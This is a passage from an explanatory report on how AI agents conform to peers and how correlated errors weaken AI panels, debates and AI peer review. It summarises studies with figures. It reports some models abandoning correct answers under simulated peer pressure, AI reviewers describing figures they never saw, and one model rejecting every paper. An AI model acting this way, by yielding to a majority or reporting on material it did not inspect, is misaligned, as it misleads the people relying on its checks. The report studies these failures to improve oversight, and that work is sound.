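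Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that it is hard to fix this by letting agents make good changes to their answers and blocking bad ones. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a program that picked out the harmful changes would already have to identify which original answers were right.

Hu tested whether a model's stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activity could be used to identify harmful changes, in which it drops a right answer for a wrong one. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of how several simulated peers had answered, and answered again. The peers always disagreed with the model and gave no reasons. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after seeing that three peers had chosen the opposite. The signals distinguished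 right first answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and test. That is better than chance, but relying on them would still let many harmful changes through or block many good ones.

In one set of 452 answer changes, Qwen abandoned a right answer 333 times and a wrong one 119 times. This ratio of almost three to one overstates the danger in an ordinary debate, because the peers always disagreed with the model, so it never had support when it started with the right answer. The count also overstates the benefit, because it treats any move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a move to another wrong one.

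Hu then let groups of agents revise their answers in response to one another. The outcome depended mostly on their initial answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time if they began mostly right and 0–32% of the time if they began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. When a minority had the right answer on a hard question, the others outvoted it at least 71% of the time, although each run had only 5 to 21 such questions.

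In the groups that began mostly wrong, discussion removed the disagreement that might have led someone to check the answer. It didn't cause these groups' errors, because a vote on their first answers would also have been wrong.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

The debate experiments above used small or older models, but current models also conform. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The study adapts Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer.

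Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it preferred. It then chose between two of the possible words (and two unrelated ones), first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. With ten such participants, these were the average increases in how often the models picked the group's word:

- 49 percentage points if the model had often used the word itself.
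- 30 points if it had never used the word but the meaning was close to its favourite.
- 24 points if the meaning was somewhat different.
- No increase if the meaning was very different.

A single participant produced a shift of 22 points towards a word that the model already used, and going from five participants to ten changed little. With ten participants, the effect ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covered only ten sentences, and several words could reasonably fill each blank, so following the group was not necessarily a mistake. If the pattern carries over to facts, a group would rarely persuade an agent that a bridge opened in 1066, but it could easily move the agent's answer from 1931 to 1933, and errors in reference works are usually plausible ones like that.

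A wrong majority also seems to mislead models more easily than a right one corrects them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models the answers of six simulated peers. Models more readily gave up a right answer when the peers agreed on a wrong one than they corrected a wrong answer when the peers agreed on the right one.

Reid and colleagues link conformity to training that makes models agreeable to users. Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* presents evidence that this training isn't the main cause. Models without it showed the same pattern of conformity, and the training partly reduced it. If Kumarappan and Mujoo are right, making assistants less agreeable won't be enough to remove the problem.

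In large groups, a slight tendency to follow the majority can build up into unanimity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, the program told one randomly chosen agent what all the others currently supported and asked for its own choice. The agents gave no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the agents' choices well in almost every case:

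P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The current balance of opinion, m, is 1 when everyone supports the first opinion, −1 when everyone supports the second and 0 when the group is evenly split. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

Suppose a model has no leaning (h = 0) and 60% of the group supports the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, which is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the agent chooses it only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

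When β is large enough and h small enough, the group's starting point can outweigh the agents' own leaning. On one question about gender, groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side when they started evenly split, but nearly all ended up on the other side when 90% of the agents started there. The groups chose renewable energy over fossil fuels however they started. The starting point could outweigh the agents' leaning in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

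Temporary pressure could have a lasting effect too. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents that could change their opinion and added 35 that never did. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed.

An earlier project from De Marzo's group, first released as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), had agents choose between meaningless options, so there was no right answer. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports on the version published in *Science Advances*. Groups running on Llama 3 70B could reach consensus only up to about 30 agents, and those on GPT-4o up to about 80. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 agents still settled on one option, which shows that agents can be unanimous without knowing anything about the question.

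Discussion does not always produce agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages to settle on a common number when they had no stake in which number they chose. The agents often failed, usually because they ran out of time or stopped making progress, and larger groups failed more often. Agreement evidently depends on how agents communicate and when they have to stop, as well as on their tendency to follow others.

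Agents that agree on an answer may have different reasons for it, which an editor who reads only the answers would miss. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that, in tests on medical questions, debate reduced the visible contradictions between agents while their explanations became less similar.

### When each agent knows something different

The strongest argument for discussion is that it can combine facts that are spread among the agents. In the experiments above, the agents usually all saw only the same question, so they had little to share except their reasoning.

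Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ana's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. Each agent sees three points for Ana and one for Ben, so without discussion they all vote for Ana. But together they know four points for Ben, which makes him the better choice if every point counts equally. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups often get such problems wrong because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

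Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents discussed choices about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted between two options. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have tipped the decision to the right one. Each model took part in 400 discussions. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

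Scores of 17–36% are worse than a coin toss, but may still be better than voting without discussion. Agents voting on their first impressions would presumably have been wrong almost every time, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Discussion corrected some of these decisions, and with the best model, most of them. Giving one agent all the facts worked better than any discussion, so an editor whose agents have read different sources should collect the relevant passages in one place before asking for a verdict, if they fit in the context window.

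Anthropic points out that making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help with hidden profiles but would also make them easier to mislead. In another of its tests, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from its contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. A group needs some way to tell a dissenter with a decisive fact from one that is wrong.

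Agents can also benefit from talking when they are searching for something and don't have to agree. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Running Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately on assigned parts of the code. The group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 12 of the same flaws as the group and nine that the group missed.

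### Should the agents vote or keep talking?

A group also needs a rule for ending the discussion. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven such rules using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Under the three consensus rules, the agents talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them accepted a shared solution. Under the four voting rules, they discussed the question for at least three rounds and then chose among the proposed solutions.

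Consensus did slightly better than voting on tests of knowledge, by 2.3 points on MMLU, 4.9 on a harder version of it and 1.3 on GPQA. Voting did better on reasoning, by 13.2 points on average, but its advantage varied widely between tasks. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Because the results are so uneven and come from one small model, it would be risky to conclude that voting is better for reasoning tasks in general.

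Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps on knowledge tasks because several agents have to check the same statement, and that voting helps on reasoning tasks because it lets agents keep pursuing different lines of thought. The experiment can't confirm either explanation. It was meant to change only the decision rule, but the voting groups also talked for longer, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 for the consensus groups. In a separate test with a fixed voting rule, more rounds of discussion slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it.

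An agent's approval of a solution may mean little. Under one voting rule, each agent could approve as many solutions as it liked, and the agents often approved all of them. The group never reached a decision in 59% of cases.

Kaesberg and colleagues got better results by making the agents more independent. In their standard discussion, agents spoke in turn, so the later ones had already read the earlier answers. Having every agent draft its own solution first improved scores by up to 3.3%. In another method, limiting communication between agents while they improved their solutions raised scores by up to 7.4%.

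### Why first answers should be on record

Separate first answers also help the person who has to judge the result. In the earlier example of three independent agents that are each 80% accurate, the first answers are unanimous on 52% of the questions and right on 98.5% of those, while a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time. If the dissenting agent always switches to the majority's answer during discussion, every final answer is unanimous, and 89.6% of them are right. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell which ones were unanimous from the start and are therefore more likely to be right.

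If the agents' first answers were recorded, an editor could check only the questions on which they initially disagreed. That would catch 92% of the group's errors without checking more than half of the questions. It would work less well if the agents shared misconceptions, because they would then agree from the start on more of their wrong answers.

An editor can also use the record to test whether discussion is worth having. On questions with known answers, the editor can count how many votes changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, between the first vote and the last. On new questions, the editor can look at why an agent changed its mind and check any fact that persuaded it.

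For this to work, the software has to save each agent's answer before showing that agent any others. Asking an agent afterwards what it originally thought is no substitute, because by then it has read the other answers. AI reviewers that can read each other's reviews need the same precaution, and one protocol for reference works, described later, hides first votes for this reason.

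## How well do AI agents check one another's work?

AI reviewers find many of the errors in a draft, but different reviewers tend to overlook the same ones, so a panel catches fewer errors than you would expect from its size. Reviewers help most when they can check something that the writer couldn't.

A reviewer that starts from a draft may approve a date it knows nothing about and accept whatever else the draft takes for granted. If an entry says that a bridge "reopened in 1933 after the flood", a reviewer may check the date without checking whether there was a flood. A reviewer may also comment on material it hasn't seen. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers of scientific papers described figures they had never received. When they received the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors.

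In a panel of AI judges, a program sends the same item to several models, with instructions on what to assess. Each model replies separately, and the program takes the majority verdict or the average score. Often the item is a pair of responses to the same question, and each model chooses the better one.

### Nine judges with the same weak points

Kohli tested nine AI judges on items with known answers and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. The judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, MNLI, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They also judged 1,000 items from each of three other tests. SNLI uses the same task with other sentences. In AlphaNLI the judges chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and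 in RewardBench they chose the better of two responses.

| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Majority, if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The figures for independent errors come from a simulation in which each judge made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates as the real one, but independently of the other judges. The real panel beat its best member by two items in 1,000 on MNLI and lost to it on the other tests. Voting still beat picking a model at random, as it did on the Colombian law questions, and the margin on MNLI was about 4.5 points.

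All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were right. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity raised the odds that the panel was right from 2.6 to 1 to 10 to 1. But if the judges had erred independently, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time, and we would expect no errors among the 319 answers instead of the 29 that occurred. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so anyone who saw the split would at least have had a warning.

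"Right" here means matching the most common answer among 100 human annotators. Kohli drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, and on some of these the judges may have given a reasonable minority answer. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel's effective number of votes rose only to 2.67.

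Simulated panels of ten human annotators were as informative as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours the humans, because a misconception that most annotators shared would have been counted as the correct answer.

Kohli also tried to improve the panel. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the majority's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. Weighting each vote by the judge's known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing one judge raised it in six of nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points.

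### Three agents that settle bets

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested a panel of models on a task closer to checking facts than sorting sentence pairs is. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and somebody has to decide afterwards whether each event happened. Kota gave this job to three models: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that is named as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. The models settled 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, and Kota compared their answers with Kalshi's own rulings. For each question, all three models read the same set of up to ten web sources.

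The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%, one percentage point (about 12 questions) better than the best single model. Three models with the same accuracies but independent errors would reach about 91.4% by simple majority, a gain of nine points. These models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

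Some of that correlation probably comes from the shared packet of sources, which Kota used in order to compare the models' reasoning. The result may therefore understate what a panel could gain if its members searched separately.

Letting the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers lowered accuracy to 76.1%, below that of any model alone. Agreement was more useful for identifying questions the models were likely to get right. When all three agreed from the start and stated high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. This rule would have settled about 12 of the 1,189 questions wrongly, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much money is at stake.

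### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. The best of 11 AI systems found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the 11 systems found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

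The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. Undetected omissions matter in an encyclopedia too, because a panel could approve every sentence about a bridge without noticing that the entry leaves out its collapse.

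Litvak also could not measure how many false alarms the systems raised in reaching the figure of 93. This matters because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every altered one. The systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were false alarms.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 papers that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. Some of those verdicts may have been fair, since publication doesn't prove that a paper is sound, but giving every paper the same verdict doesn't help readers tell sound papers from flawed ones. When each paper contained one planted flaw, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

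### Eight reviewers at a conference

Unlike finding planted errors, much of a real review involves judgments without definite answers, such as whether a method suits the question or a result matters. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviewers on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used up to eight models from different families and followed each paper from the separate reviews through the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion to the final decision.

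Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Wei and colleagues found that even all the AI reviews combined missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

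Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In the last stage, nine AI models each decided whether to accept a paper. All nine went against the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews, because the conference had used them to make its decisions.

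Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which compares human and AI reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, also found excessive agreement among AI reviewers. It adds that authors can raise their AI scores significantly by having a language model rewrite the paper. If several AI reviewers respond to the same rewriting, their agreement may reflect the prose more than the research.

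Human reviews can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. Sixteen percent found none. Some of the weaknesses that only humans raised in the conference study may therefore have been trivial or mistaken. That study's main measure of missed weaknesses also gave the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The conference study shows that AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do, but it can't show how often the AI panel was wrong about the science.

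King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that on every measure they could construct, AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to compare reviews by Claude Opus with human ones, and that AI models think alike. King and Worthington also had former editors judge the reviews, but Li doubts that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can judge the scientific depth of its reviews.

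King and Worthington could be right about individual reviews without contradicting Wei and colleagues. An AI's review might be the best choice for an editor who is choosing just one, but the editor might still learn more by adding a human's review than another AI's.

### What every reviewer missed

Wei and colleagues could count missed weaknesses only because they had human reviews for comparison. Chang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Screening* why a panel's own verdicts can't supply that information. They consider AI agents that screen items for a human expert, who judges only the items they pass on.

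Suppose the agents all perceive papers in much the same way, so that whether a paper is sound affects their verdicts only through how the paper looks to them. If 30% of the papers with a certain look are sound, any rule based on the agents' verdicts will misjudge at least 30% of those papers, however many agents vote. The verdicts would be the same if 70% of those papers were sound. So no statistic calculated from the verdicts can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one without an assumption about how the agents err.

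Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions. All 200 could be good enough to publish, or none, and the nominations alone don't show which. Human experts then read the 200 and accept 120, so 60% of the nominations were good. Their decisions reveal almost nothing about the other 800 papers, so the reviewers could have found anywhere from 13% of the acceptable papers (if all 800 are acceptable) to 100% (if none are).

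A record of who nominated what narrows the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30, each pair shared 6, and all three nominated 12. Leave out every paper that the third reviewer nominated. The first reviewer then has 36 accepted papers, and the second found 6 of them, or one in six. If the second reviewer also found one in six of the acceptable papers that the first one missed, its other 30 finds came from a total of 180, and both reviewers missed the remaining 150:

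papers missed = 30 × 30 / 6 = 150

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With AI reviewers, the method gives a minimum for the total number of acceptable papers. Reviewers that think alike find the same papers more often than chance would predict, so the second reviewer's success rate on papers the first one missed is probably below one in six. The panel therefore found 120 of at least 270 acceptable papers, or at most 44%. The calculation fails if the reviewers specialize in different subjects, because their findings will overlap very little even if they miss nothing.

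In the same record, each of the three reviewers found 30 papers that the other two missed. A fourth reviewer of the same kind should therefore add no more than 30, though a different kind of reviewer might add more.

Without making assumptions about the agents, the only way to estimate how many papers the panel missed is to have the experts read a random sample of the ones it rejected. In this example, reading 192 of the 800 would be enough to estimate the number to within 50 papers, with 95% confidence. A larger panel would not change the sample size needed. Similarly, an encyclopedia editor could check a sample of the sentences that no agent flagged.

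A study of AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations, shows why it is useful to check the items that AI reviewers reject. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of AI skeptics reviewed 5,898 possible errors in such notes and confirmed about a tenth. Two clinicians then judged a few of the serious ones that the panel had dismissed, without knowing which ones it had dismissed. One clinician considered all nine they judged to be real errors, and the other considered all four to be real. The sample was tiny and contained only serious cases, so it can't give the panel's overall error rate, but anyone who read only the panel's confirmed findings would have missed those errors.

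### When another reviewer helps

The easiest way to have a model's draft checked is to have the same model review it in a new session, where it can't see the conversation that produced the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that reviews in a new session found more errors than reviews in the original session. But Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reanalysed the data without a run of doubtful origin, and the difference was no longer significant. Reviewing twice in the original session did worse than reviewing once there or in a new session.

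Song then compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%. Still, 35 errors appeared in both of these reviews, more than the 24 or so expected if the reviewers were independent.

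The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. In the 29 pieces that allowed a fair comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors than Claude did when reviewing its own work. All these figures are rough, because Song matched comments to errors with an automatic keyword method and Claude's results varied between its three sets of reviews, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The mixed pair used the best of those sets.

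A reviewer that knows less than the writer can also do harm. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms to the models' own training. In most of these, the model claimed that a tool or feature in the text did not exist. An agent that acted on such a comment would delete a correct statement.

More reasoning has not reliably helped agents find errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors with a high reasoning setting and 66 with reasoning off, while GPT-5.4 found 56 with the high setting and 60 with reasoning off. Differences this small could be due to chance.

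Tools make a clearer difference, because they let a reviewer observe things that the draft doesn't contain. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists searching for current facts, pulling exact passages out of logs or tables, and running code or mathematical checks. (Checking claims against source documents is the most important case for reference works, and a later section covers it.)

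*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how much being able to play a computer game helps an agent judge whether the game meets a list of requirements. Agents that could only read the code recognised 63.0% of the unmet requirements, and agents that could also play the game recognised 71.1%. Both kinds correctly approved about 91–92% of the met requirements. By Bayes' rule, approval from an agent that could only read the code raises the odds that a requirement is met about 2.5-fold, and approval from one that could also play raises them about 3.2-fold. Being able to play the game clearly helped, but agents that could do so still approved 29% of the unmet requirements.

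A program that inspects the result directly can do better than an AI judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), agents carried out 120 tasks in ordinary software, and human judges decided which ones had succeeded. An AI judge that read the record of each agent's actions matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, while a program that examined the final state of the software matched it on 113. Many of the agents' mistakes made only a small difference on screen, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

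AI agents also seem to check work better when they know exactly what to look for. To score AI reviews of papers with planted errors, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of models to decide whether each review mentioned a given error. The panel agreed with a human annotator on 127 of 132 decisions, though all 132 concerned one astrophysics paper. In the other five, the panel counted the error as mentioned and the human did not. Deciding whether a review mentions a known error is a much narrower job than finding the error, so doing it well doesn't imply being able to find errors.

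A reviewer can also produce evidence that others can test. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an agent reviews a computer program by writing and running its own tests. If it rejects the program for giving wrong answers, it must also submit an input intended to make the program fail, and an outside judge checks the result. If the judge confirms the failure, the program is known to be faulty regardless of the reviewer's opinion or how many other reviewers share it. An approval means only that the reviewer's own tests found nothing wrong, which doesn't prove the program is correct.

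## What does a contradiction show that agreement does not?

If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Agreement doesn't show whether the statements are true or false. Suppose one encyclopedia article gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1933. An editor who knows nothing about the bridge can be certain that there is a mistake. The contradiction doesn't show which date is wrong, and both are wrong if the bridge opened in 1929. If both articles give 1931, they may both be right or both be wrong.

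Contradictions also give a minimum number of errors. In an earlier example, two agents gave the same answer to 80 of 100 questions and different answers to the other 20. Each question has one right answer, so the agents made at least 20 errors between them, and their average error rate is at least 10%. Their answers don't give a useful maximum, because all 80 shared answers might be wrong.

This minimum covers only the questions where the agents disagree. When they share an error, their answers agree, so finding it requires a different kind of question.

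### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors by asking models about a claim and also about its opposite. They tested 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five data sets. For four of the sets they built pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Each model judged the two claims separately, so it could respond to a pair in four ways:

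- It accepts only the true claim, which is correct.
- It accepts both claims, so it must be wrong about one of them.
- It accepts only the false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip.
- It rejects both claims. This is also a contradiction, but the model hasn't accepted anything false.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim on 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. On 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Anyone can count these 6 pairs without knowing which number is larger, because a model that accepts both claims has accepted a false one. The count shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, a minimum that Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

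The answers don't reveal the other 4 errors. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, each model is consistent and the two agree. Someone who couldn't do the arithmetic couldn't tell this from two models agreeing on the right answer. The same answers would be right or wrong depending on which claim is true. A statistic calculated from the answers alone therefore can't raise the minimum above 6% unless it assumes something about how the models err.

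The answers set only a very loose maximum on false agreement. If both models accept the same claim in 90 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

### Why consistent models leave fewer traces

In the experiment, contradictions exposed most of the false agreement in the models' own answers. But many of the models tended to answer "yes" too readily, and a model that says yes to everything accepts both claims in every pair. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted the cutoff for a "yes" and repeated the count. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. They had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which pushes a probe towards giving opposite verdicts. The table shows the share of false agreement that contradictions exposed:

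| | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Tone of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Models' answers, cutoff adjusted | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

On the passage questions, both probes flipped in 73% of their false agreements, and no search for contradictions can find these cases. A perfectly consistent model would produce no contradictions, even if it got every pair backwards. A low count of contradictions can therefore mean that two models make few errors or that they make them consistently.

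With the cutoff adjusted, 8–37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on the three harder sets, but contradictions alone could prove only 2–11% false. On the simple facts, less than 3% were false.

The method also depends on pairs of statements that contradict each other. For an encyclopedia, one such pair would be "the bridge opened before 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932 or later." Accepting both "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge reopened in 1933" would not show an error, because both can be true. In the experiment, only the simple facts came with true logical opposites. For the other sets, Gorbett and colleagues used templates based on the answer labels, such as pairing a review with the claim that it is positive and the claim that it is negative.

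### A different family made little difference

Gorbett and colleagues also checked whether models from different families share fewer errors. They used the probes for this, so the results concern the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. For one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. For another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

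Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average. Without them, the first probe still showed a drop of about one percentage point, and the second showed no change.

The lower correlation helps so little because it affects only part of false agreement. As the formula given earlier shows, two models with independent errors still accept some of the same false claims by chance, and chance accounted for about half of the false agreement in this experiment. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so someone choosing a second model should measure the rate for that pair. The result is compatible with Chen's finding that answers from three different models beat three answers from one model, since even the same-family pairs here were two different models.

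The consistency floor gives the minimum number of shared errors, but finding most of the hidden ones requires other evidence, such as the probes' uncertainty. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting them. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. But the more accurate probe's uncertainty was more useful alone for finding shared errors than when combined with the other's, or than any other pattern across the two probes.

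### Disagreement as a warning sign

Where two models do disagree, the disagreement can warn of an error without an answer key. In the method of Gorbett and Jana, mentioned earlier, the signal is the second model's perplexity when it reads the first model's answer:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer. The perplexity is 2 if every token gets a probability of one half, and 100 if every token gets one in a hundred. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged the mistake.

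Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. On 15 pairings for MMLU, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They also compared it with other signals, using pairings in which the second model was clearly more accurate:

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School arithmetic |
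|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model's verdict when asked if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the third row, asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked hardly better than a coin toss, but having it answer the question itself worked well on all four tests. This fits the difference between approving a date and supplying one, though larger models may be better at judging answers.

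The 0.90 for arithmetic needs careful interpretation because, in several of those pairings, the second model was right on 90% of the problems and the first on 24% or 37%. When models this far apart in accuracy disagree, the weaker one is nearly always wrong, so the second model served almost as an answer key. Someone with access to the second model would do better to use its answers directly.

The warning also fails when the second model has the same gaps as the first. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with a source text, the AUROC was 0.42, so right answers looked slightly more suspicious than wrong ones. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to similar knowledge gaps or nearly identical accuracy. High perplexity is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because the second model may only have expected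 a different wording.

### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

A reference work offers another opportunity, because its articles often mention the same facts. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system at Stanford University, CLAIRE, that looks for facts in Wikipedia that other parts of Wikipedia contradict. It works like this:

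1. A language model splits a passage into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each.
2. For each claim, CLAIRE searches Wikipedia's text, tables and summary boxes for related passages.
3. It reads what it has found and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up the difference between people or places with similar names, or ask a language model to explain an unfamiliar term.
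4. It gives the claim a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and shows the evidence to a person, who decides.

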